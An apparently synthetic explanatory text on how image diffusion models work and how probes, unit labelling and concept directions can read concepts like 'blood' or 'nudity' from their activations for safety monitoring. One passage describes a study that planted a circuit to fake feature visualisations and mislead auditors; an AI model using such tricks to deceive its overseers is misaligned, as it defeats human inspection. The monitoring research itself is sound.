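# Internal Concepts in Image Models and Their Use in Safety Monitoring

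## How an image generator works and where a monitor can look

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or a chain of several, that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. The model computes many intermediate numbers between the prompt and the picture. Researchers have asked whether concepts such as "nudity" or "blood" appear in those numbers in a form that a person can identify and a program can detect. Companies that run image generators commonly screen the prompt before generation and the picture after it. A detector that reads the intermediate numbers could in principle catch a harmful image whose prompt looked innocent, and stop generation before the picture is finished.

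### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks for "a surgeon at work in an operating theatre". This is a near-boundary request, meaning it is harmless but close enough to forbidden gore that a crude detector may flag it.

A text encoder, which is a language network, turns the prompt into a text embedding, a sequence of vectors with roughly one for each word or word fragment. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained the text encoder together with the image network in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which describes the design that most current generators descend from. Developers now usually use a large existing encoder instead. The five generators used in *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose parameters anyone can download, all take their embeddings mainly from general-purpose models of the Qwen and InternVL families. Some systems also change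 the prompt before encoding it. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a separate language model rewrites the request and adds details of lighting, materials and layout, so the encoder may receive different words from those the user typed.

Most image networks work on a latent, a grid of numbers much smaller than the picture itself. Developers first train an autoencoder, which compresses pictures into latents and can expand a latent back into pixels in a single pass. The compression mostly discards detail that the eye would miss. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the grid is 16 times coarser than the picture in each direction and holds 64 numbers per cell, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels goes from about 3.1 million colour values to 262,144 numbers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 reaches the same total with a finer grid and 16 numbers per cell. A few recent generators, covered in *Pixel-Space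 Diffusion Transformers* (2026), denoise pixels directly.

The generator starts a new picture by filling the latent with random numbers, since there is no existing image to compress. The denoising network receives this noisy latent, the text embedding and the current noise level, and estimates the noise. The generator then uses the estimate to make the latent slightly less noisy. Each such round is called a denoising step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that early diffusion models typically needed 1,000 steps. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40, and a version trained to imitate it takes 4. The first steps settle the overall structure, and later ones add fine detail. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the latent into the full-size picture of the operating theatre.

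Most denoising networks are either U-Nets or transformers. Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net, which processes the latent at coarser and then finer resolutions. At several layers, cross-attention lets each part of the image draw on the text vectors most relevant to it. Newer generators mostly use transformers. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the Stable Diffusion 3 series, in which text and image run in separate streams that exchange information through joint attention, so the text vectors also change from layer to layer. A network's activations are the numbers inside its layers while it processes an input. According to *DiT-Reward* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 38 layers with 2,432 numbers per position. Counting only each layer's output, one patch of the unfinished image yields 92,416 activations per pass.

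### The noising equation and the one-step estimate

To train the network, developers take the clean latent $z_0$ of a real picture, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and adjust the network until it can estimate that noise. The mixture at noise level $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. Anyone who knows the noise can solve this for the clean latent. The network supplies an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, and putting it in gives a guess at the finished latent from any step along the way:

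$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

*Score-based Denoising Diffusion with Non-Isotropic Gaussian Noise Models* (2022) gives both formulas in this notation. The one-step estimate needs a line of arithmetic and no extra network run, which makes it attractive for monitoring.

The estimate is poor early in generation, and more training cannot fix this. Many clean pictures could have produced the same very noisy latent, and the network's best prediction under its training objective is their average, which Lai and colleagues point out is blurry, especially at high noise. The formula also magnifies errors in the predicted noise early on. Near the start, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.04$, an error of 0.5 in the predicted noise moves the estimate by about 2.4, compared with about 0.4 late in generation, when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$.

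Many current generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 among them, are flow-matching models, a close relative that the term "diffusion model" includes here. They mix noise and picture in a straight line. If $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean latent), then $z_s = s\,z_{\text{clean}} + (1-s)\,\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $v = z_{\text{clean}} - \epsilon$ in place of the noise. The one-step estimate becomes

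$$\hat z_{\text{clean}} = z_s + (1-s)\,v .$$

Wang and colleagues decoded these estimates for a sample picture of a cartoon character at a computer, generated by Z-Image-Turbo in nine steps. By the third or fourth step, the estimate showed recognisable parts of the scene, while the latent still looked like noise.

### Guidance

Generators commonly exaggerate the influence of the prompt, using a method called classifier-free guidance that Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the prompt is sometimes missing, with an empty placeholder $\varnothing$ in its place, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt $c$ and without one. During generation the network runs both ways at every step, and the difference between the two predictions steers the image:

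$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big] .$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\gamma = 1$ the result is the ordinary prompted prediction. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the generator also moves away from what it would have drawn without the prompt, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains. If one entry of the predicted noise is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, $\gamma = 3$ gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is larger than either prediction. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance made the pictures more faithful but less diverse.

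Guidance complicates monitoring because each step produces two sets of activations, one from the prompted run and one from the unprompted run, and "the predicted noise" may mean either run's prediction or the blend. A study has to specify which of these it uses. The bracketed difference between the two predictions could serve as a signal because it isolates what the prompt contributes. If the predictions were perfect, this difference would correspond to a classifier that judges how well the unfinished picture fits the prompt, but Ho and Salimans caution that no such classifier need exist for a real, imperfect network.

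### Networks that only recognise pictures

Much of the evidence about visual concepts comes from networks that don't generate images. A vision transformer, for example, cuts a picture into patches, represents each patch by a vector, adds one summary vector for the whole picture (the CLS token), and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. It outputs a label or a vector that other programs can use.

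Recognition networks are easier to study than generators because they run once on a clean picture, whereas a generator's network runs repeatedly on a changing mixture of picture and noise. Results from recognition networks therefore do not necessarily hold for generators. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about how a network encodes something is well defined only for a particular model, location in that model, definition of the concept and test set. Finding a direction for "striped" in a recognition network is a reason to look for one in a generator, but little evidence that the generator has one.

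### Where a detector can look

| Place | What the detector reads | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The prompt, as typed or as rewritten | Before generation |
| Text embedding | The vectors that the text encoder produces | Before the first denoising step |
| Activations | Numbers inside the denoising network's layers | During every step |
| Predicted noise | The network's output (in flow-matching models, the velocity) | At the end of each pass |
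| Latent | The unfinished image, or the one-step estimate of the clean one | At every step |
| Finished image | Pixels | After decoding |

A prompt filter checks only the prompt, an output classifier checks the finished image, and an internal monitor checks anything in between. Internal monitors vary widely, most importantly in whether they read the latent or the activations.

A latent is a picture in a compressed format. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from latents to pixels on only 100 latent–image pairs, and this was enough to produce recognisable pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. A detector on the latent is therefore an image classifier applied to an unfinished image. Wang and colleagues built theirs from a standard image classifier with about 89 million parameters, replacing the first layer so that it would accept latents. Such a detector learns to recognise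 blood through its own training, so its success is evidence that the unfinished picture shows blood, but not that the generator has an internal concept of blood.

This distinction is not completely sharp, for two reasons. The autoencoder of Qwen-Image-2.0 had an extra training objective that made its latents more similar to the representations of a semantic model, so they encode somewhat more than compressed pixels. The one-step estimate also includes the network's own prediction, which supplies nearly all of the estimate's recognisable content near the start of generation. The estimate is still a forecast of the picture, so it gives a detector information about what the network is about to draw, but not about how the network computes it.

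In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the predicted noise, reasoning that it depends on the prompt and should therefore carry the prompt's meaning. That is plausible, but the predicted noise is the denoising network's output. The text embedding is an input to the network, so a detector there shows what the text encoder represents. When the encoder is a large language model, it would be surprising if that didn't include "blood". Only a detector on the denoising network's activations directly tests whether that network represents the concept.

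### What it means to encode a concept

A concept, for present purposes, is a property that people can name and recognise in images. Imagine a layer with just two units, whose activations for some picture are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and suppose that the amount of blood in the picture always equals

$$0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 .$$

A gory picture with activations (3, 4) scores 5, and a bloodless one with activations (4, −3) scores 0. This encoding is linear because a weighted sum of the activations, which amounts to the position along one direction in the plane, gives the strength of the concept. Looking only at the first unit would mislead, since it is more active on the bloodless picture. If the amount of blood instead equaled $a_1$ regardless of $a_2$, the encoding would be local, because one identifiable unit would carry the concept, and someone could sensibly label that unit "blood". In a real network,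 a concept is local if it is encoded in a few identifiable units or layers.

Locality and linearity are independent properties. A concept can spread over thousands of units and still lie along a single direction. A single unit could also mark blood by values either far above or far below zero, in which case the representation would be local but not linear.

An encoding across several units can also be nonlinear. Suppose blood is present whenever the point $(a_1, a_2)$ lies on a circle of radius 5, and absent at the centre. Blood is then present at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) but absent at their midpoint, (0, 0). No weighted sum with a cut-off can separate these cases, because any sum that puts both points above the cut-off also puts their midpoint above it. A detector that squares the activations could separate them. Shapes of this sort occur in real models. Lee and colleagues list language models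 that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a study in which DINOv2, a vision model, encodes handwritten digits by closeness to central points instead of along directions.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode every feature along a direction, is false. Many examples support the weak form, that networks encode some features this way, and it is very hard to refute. This matters because the usual tools assume linearity. These include linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a concept from activations, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

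The choice of concept can matter as much as the geometry. Lee and colleagues describe work on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99%. Similarly, a weak probe result for "nudity" in an image model could mean that the model uses categories that don't match the word.

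### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People arguing for internal monitors can confuse three claims: that the activations contain information about a concept, that the model uses this information when it generates an image, and that a monitor reading this information does better than an output classifier.

Presence is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a probe on some pictures and test it on others, and high accuracy means the information is present. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that either the information is missing or the probe is too simple to extract it. A more powerful probe has the same problem as latent detectors, because it may compute the concept itself. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) documents this preference and its limits.

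Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks encoded linguistic properties even when their main task did not require them. One kind of test erases the information a probe has found and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews earlier experiments of this type, which found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task. An equivalent test for an image generator would weaken the "blood" direction and check whether blood, and little else, disappears from the pictures.

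Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both kinds of test on a 12-layer vision transformer that had learned to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten per image, without error. They trained linear probes to read the count from individual patches and from the CLS token. They also used activation patching, which copies activations from the run on one image into the run on another, and checked whether the answer changed.

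In the middle layers, the probes could recover the count only weakly from patches that contained an object. But when Huang and Chang copied such a patch from an image with two objects onto the same object in an image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the answer. The probes also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the last layers.

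The experiment used one small recognition network and a set of toy images, with 20 image pairs for the patching. The finding of non-use is also uncertain, because copying a single patch might have no effect if other patches carry the same information. Still, one clean counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily rely on information a probe can read. The results from the middle layers show that a network can also rely on information a probe can't read.

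If a trace in the activations reliably accompanies blood in the picture, a monitor can detect blood from it, whether or not the network uses that trace to generate the image. However, the trace may not match the picture as reliably on unfamiliar requests. Information that the network does use doesn't guarantee a good monitor either, because it may be hard for a simple detector to read.

Showing that an internal monitor does better than an output classifier therefore requires a direct comparison. Both detectors must judge the same requests against the same labels, after comparable training and with thresholds that produce the same number of false alarms. The requests should include borderline ones like the surgeon example. If the labels describe the finished picture, the output classifier has an advantage because it inspects that picture directly. An internal monitor that only matches the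 classifier may still be worth having if it stops generation early, but that benefit should be reported as a saving in computation.

### Measuring a detector

An invented example covers the few measures used in the comparisons. A detector scores 1,000 requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and its scores fall into three bands.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 80 | 45 |
| Middle | 15 | 90 |
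| Low | 5 | 765 |

If the operator flags only high scores, the detector catches 80 of the 100 harmful cases, a true-positive rate of 80%. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Flagging the middle band as well raises the true-positive rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 15%. Some papers, including *Seeing It Before It Happens*, report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful cases, which is 15% here.

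AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This detector reaches about 0.94. But an operator has to pick one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently there.

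F1 describes a single threshold and combines two quantities: the true-positive rate, also called recall, and precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. With only high scores flagged, precision is 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71 .$$

Accuracy, the share of all requests that the detector sorts correctly, is 93.5% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%. F1 avoids this problem, since a detector that never flagged anything would score 0. However, F1 depends on the mix of requests, so the original detector would get a lower F1 on a test set with a smaller share of harmful ones, even if both of its rates stayed the same.

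## Studies that read concepts from single units and from directions

If a network encodes concepts in single units, a researcher can in principle label the units one by one. Early studies of recognition networks tried this. Later studies mostly looked for directions across many units, a few of them in diffusion models.

### Labelling units by overlap

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of units in convolutional networks, an older kind of recognition network that slides small filters over the picture. Each unit is one filter and produces a coarse map of how active it is at each position. Bau and colleagues merged several existing image collections into one with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most pictures, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to each concept.

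To score a unit $k$, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the picture $x$ and marked the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. Then they compared it with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled as concept $c$, by dividing the area the two regions share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|} .$$

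A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score, the intersection over union, was above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since the two regions could cover 100 pixels each and share only 8, and the score would still pass at 8/192, or about 0.042. A strict cut-off would be unfair because a unit counts as active at only one position in 200, and a bed or a stretch of sky covers much more of a picture than that. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

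*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports how often people agreed with the labels given to units in AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, after it was trained on scene recognition. In the first layer, raters could make sense of 57 of the 96 units, of which 36 picked out colours and 2 picked out objects. In the fifth layer, they could make sense of 194 of the 256 units, of which 12 picked out colours and 114 picked out objects. For these interpretable units, raters accepted the automatic label 37% of the time in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted labels written by other people 82% of the time in the first layer and 91% in the fifth.

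The training task also affected which concepts individual units detected. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

With hundreds of units and over a thousand concepts, some units might match a concept by luck. Random combinations of units might also match concepts just as well as single units do. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the fifth layer, which replaces its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. In the earlier two-unit example, where the amount of blood was $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$, one particular rotation would turn that sum into a single unit. If most directions matched some concept, a random rotation would leave about as many detectors as before. Instead, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the match between concepts and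 individual units is not due to chance.

A network can work about as well when its concepts don't line up with single units. A rotation that mixes the units destroys no information, and the following layers can learn to work with the mixtures. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's top layers on rotated activations, the network reached 51.7% accuracy on scenes, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation. Rotation doesn't hurt a linear probe either, because the probe also learns its own weights. Whether "blood" has its own unit therefore matters a good deal when a person inspects the network, but it hardly affects a monitor that learns from examples.

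### Whether people can predict a unit's activation

A label is useful only if it helps someone predict when the unit will be active. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether online workers could make this kind of prediction from example pictures. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen units from nine recognition networks, with about 30 people per unit.

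Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs. None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters and is the oldest design that Zimmermann and colleagues name, although the others included a network with 89 million parameters and networks trained on 400 million images.

The 80% figure overstates how clear the units are, because the two new pictures were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme pictures. Performance fell sharply with pictures at the 99th percentile of activation, and further at the 95th and 85th. They also checked whether the less extreme pictures came from a separate mode of the unit's behaviour, which would have made the harder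 test unfair, but found a single smooth distribution of activations. Most pictures a monitor processes would fall in the middle of that distribution, where a label based on the top examples is least informative.

The study tested only single units, so it does not show whether directions would have been easier to interpret. It was also expensive, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) have since automated the measurement in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, and their scores correlate well with the human ones.

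### Pictures generated to activate a unit

Feature visualisation is another way to find out what a unit detects. It starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. For a feather unit, for instance, the result can be a convincing picture of feathers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these synthetic pictures helped participants less than real photographs did, for every network they tested with both. In the harder trials, participants who had only synthetic pictures did little better than chance.

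In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that feature visualisations can also be faked. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, a tampered unit detects feathers as before. During feature visualisation, the circuit connects the unit to a doughnut detector instead, so the visualisation shows doughnuts. Tampering with every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A developer could use such a circuit to mislead an outside auditor, but would have reason to do so only if auditors relied on feature visualisation.

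The same study found a problem with visualisations even when the network had not been tampered with. If a visualisation of "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third.

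Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on feature visualisation. Even a perfect visualisation shows only where a function is highest, and perhaps where it is lowest, and many functions share those two points but differ everywhere else. For neural networks in general, no method can use the two extremes to guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds even for convex or monotonic functions. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that visualisations are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend them for exploring a network but advise against using them as confirmation.

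### Directions learned from examples

Reading a concept from a direction doesn't require the concept to have its own unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced what became the standard method for recognition networks. To find a direction for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

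So far this is just a linear probe. Kim and colleagues added a test of whether the direction matters to the network's answers, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose that $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for picture $x$, and $h_k$ is the function that the rest of the network computes from them to score the class $k$, such as "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

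$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v ,$$

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of pictures of class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of pictures of class } k} .$$

With two units and a concept direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a picture's sensitivity is the dot product of its gradient and $v$. A gradient of (2, 1) gives a sensitivity of 2.0, and a gradient of (1, −1) gives −0.2. The score is the fraction of pictures with positive sensitivity, so if 80 of 100 zebra pictures are positive, the score is 0.8.

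Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even if both sets are random, so a high score from one direction proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures each time. A meaningless direction should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it, so its TCAV score should average 0.5 over many runs. A t-test checks whether the average differs from 0.5, and the researcher discards the concept if it doesn't. This test rejected a direction for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet.

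To test TCAV where the right answer was approximately known, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. The researchers then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate whether it had learned to use the photograph or the words. TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. When 50 online workers used saliency maps, a rival method that highlights the pixels that influenced a decision, they correctly identified whether the photograph or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

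TCAV tests a little more than whether a concept is present, since it uses the network's response to the direction. But it considers only the sign of that response, so a tiny positive effect on every zebra picture gives a perfect score. The direction may also represent more than the concept in its label. When Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The direction evidently also represented suits and ties.

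Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined three problems with concept directions, partly with synthetic pictures whose contents they controlled. A direction for "striped" may also encode another concept that tends to occur with stripes. It may also encode position, so that it mainly detects stripes on the right of the picture. Directions for the same concept at two layers generally have different effects on the output, so a result for one layer may not hold for the whole network. In a skin-cancer classifier, overlapping concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret, and the choice of the "random" comparison pictures could considerably change what a direction meant. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking how similar the directions for related concepts are, and mapping where in the picture a direction applies.

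### Depth and the main object in a diffusion model

For monitoring, it matters what a generator's activations contain while the picture is still noise. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for two properties in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses a U-Net: how far away each part of the scene is, and which pixels belong to the main object. The model received no depth information in training.

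Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each. Two existing vision models labelled the finished pictures, one outlining the main object and the other estimating relative depth. After removing unsuitable pictures, they had 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them. The probes read the self-attention layers, in which different positions of the image exchange information. At layer $l$ and step $t$, the probe for the main object computes

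$$\hat d = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Interp}(W a_{l,t})\big) .$$

Here $a_{l,t}$ is the grid of activations, $W$ turns the activations at each position into one score for "object" and one for "background", and Interp enlarges the result to full size. The softmax converts the two scores into probabilities. In a layer with 1,280 activations per position, $W$ has 2,560 weights, and the same weights apply at every position, so the probe is too simple to recognise objects on its own. The depth probe works the same way, but with one output per position and no softmax.

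Chen and colleagues scored the probes for the main object with the Dice coefficient, $2|A\cap B| / (|A|+|B|)$, which is 1 when the predicted and labelled regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. They scored the depth probes with root-mean-square error. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the attention layer of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which processes the latent but isn't used in denoising. They also trained probes on a copy of the denoising network with random weights.

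| What the probe read | Main object: Dice (higher is better) | Depth: error (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

By step 5, the probes on the denoising network had nearly reached their peak accuracy. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2, when a person looking at the decoded latent would have seen almost nothing. The vision model that had labelled the main objects couldn't detect them in those early pictures.

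This looks promising for early monitoring, but the comparison gives the activations an advantage. The pictures and the autoencoder both came from the noisy latent. A sensible monitor would use the one-step estimate of the finished picture, which becomes recognisable sooner. That would probably close some of the gap at step 5.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information the probes had found. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline, leaving the prompt and starting noise unchanged. The object's median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69 over 1,855 attempts, compared with the 0.46 expected if the activations had no influence on layout. The object therefore moved towards the new position, though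 not exactly onto it. When they shifted the depth map in the same way, the median error relative to the new map fell from 1.02 to 0.63. Attempts to move the object at later steps failed, which fits with the model settling the layout early.

Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that one model both represents and uses two geometric properties. Other researchers have edited pictures along directions in the U-Net's bottleneck, its coarsest layer, which also suggests that directions affect what these models draw. But a safety monitor mostly has to identify what an object is rather than where it is. Chen and colleagues also removed sexual and violent pictures from their data for ethical reasons, so evidence on those subjects has to come from trials of the monitors themselves.

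### The limits of probes

Without the intervention, the probe results would have shown only that the concept was present in the network's activations, because a probe learns to use anything that correlates with the label, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. Huang and Chang's counting network was an example. Even showing that a concept is present requires controls for chance and for what the probe can learn on its own.

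One safeguard is to test the probe on a network with random weights. Its activations still depend on the input and can preserve much of it, such as where the bright and dark areas are, but nothing the probe reads from them can have been learned by the network. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, only the difference between 0.85 and 0.30 should therefore be credited to training.

Hewitt and Liang introduced another safeguard in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language networks. They gave each distinct word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. An image version could declare that chairs and dogs count as "yes", and cars and spoons as "no". The network had no reason to learn this grouping, so a probe that does well on it must have memorised it. The difference between the two accuracies, which the review *Understanding AI from the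 Inside* also recommends reporting, is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 90% is little evidence that the model represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang found that, in identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which supports the common preference for linear probes.

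Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing that helps with the arbitrary labels, which can be wrong. If the activations identify each object type clearly, even a simple probe can learn an arbitrary grouping of object types. Low selectivity may then reflect rich activations more than a powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case of this kind, in which a probe reached 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

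Correlated concepts are a bigger problem for safety monitoring, and neither the random-network comparison nor the control task detects them. Suppose 90% of the bloody pictures in a training set show someone lying down, but only 10% of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects only people lying down would classify 90% of both kinds correctly. It would beat the random network, because recognising posture takes training, and it could pass a control task. But it would flag the surgeon's patient before the first incision and miss a bleeding person standing up. Testing the probe on pictures that show blood or a person lying down, but not both, would reveal the error. These tests should include pictures from near-boundary requests.

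Real datasets have the same problem. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Their directions were nearly the same, and steering a generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair such as moustaches. A test of whether a network uses a concept can fail in the same way as a probe. If the network relies on beards, a test for "necktie" may wrongly indicate that it relies on neckties. Methods that examine one concept at a time can't separate the two.

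Researchers often try many layers and report the one where the probe does best. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, points out that this may be only the layer where the two sets of examples differ most on the surface. This matters little for a monitor as long as new requests differ in the same way, but it makes the probe's best layer a poor guide to where the network stores a concept.

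### Newer results from vision encoders

In *Sophon* (2026), linear probes on the vision transformers DINOv2 and SigLIP identified spatial relations such as left and right with about 85% accuracy, mostly in layers 11 to 20. The results matched those for CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures paired with text. Since DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, the ability to represent these relations doesn't seem to depend on language.

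Two studies on object binding show how high probe accuracy can mislead. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. The probes did this reliably, especially on DINOv2, and the study concluded that these networks learn to group patches into objects. It did not show that the networks use this grouping for other tasks.

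*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) broke the result down by distance. The probe was less likely to group two patches of the same object the further apart they were, though the likelihood levelled off above zero. The networks were also more likely to group separate objects of the same class than objects of different classes. Much of what had looked like a concept of "the same object" therefore reflected a mixture of closeness and shared class. The pattern was about as strong in CLIP. In MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the probes did little better than chance.

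The correlated-concept problem appears here too, even though the study was careful and the concept sounds simple. Similarly, a probe for "nudity" could be detecting a mixture of bare skin and the settings where nudity typically appears, and its average accuracy would not reveal this.

### Newer results from diffusion transformers

Linear probes can also read concepts from diffusion transformers, but how well depends on the layer, the noise level and the training. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) cites work in which image content was easiest to read from the middle layers of a diffusion transformer. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probed for ImageNet classes at three noise levels, with a separate linear classifier for each layer and level. In pixel-space models, the class was much easier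 to read when the network had been trained to predict the clean image rather than the velocity. In models that used DINOv2 latents, the class was easy to read with either training target.

The networks in that study received no class label, so the probes could not simply recover one from the input. This control matters for text-to-image models because the prompt ordinarily enters the denoising network, and a probe that detects "blood" there may be detecting only the word in the prompt.

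Several studies use early activations to predict how a picture will turn out. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some activations show the layout and the beginnings of the content about 20% of the way through generation, while the latent is still noisy. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) found that in FLUX, a widely used diffusion transformer, an object usually came out well if the attention for its word settled early on one compact region, but often didn't if that attention was scattered. This could help explain why a generator sometimes ignores part of a prompt, which is useful for monitoring because a violent prompt doesn't always produce a violent picture.

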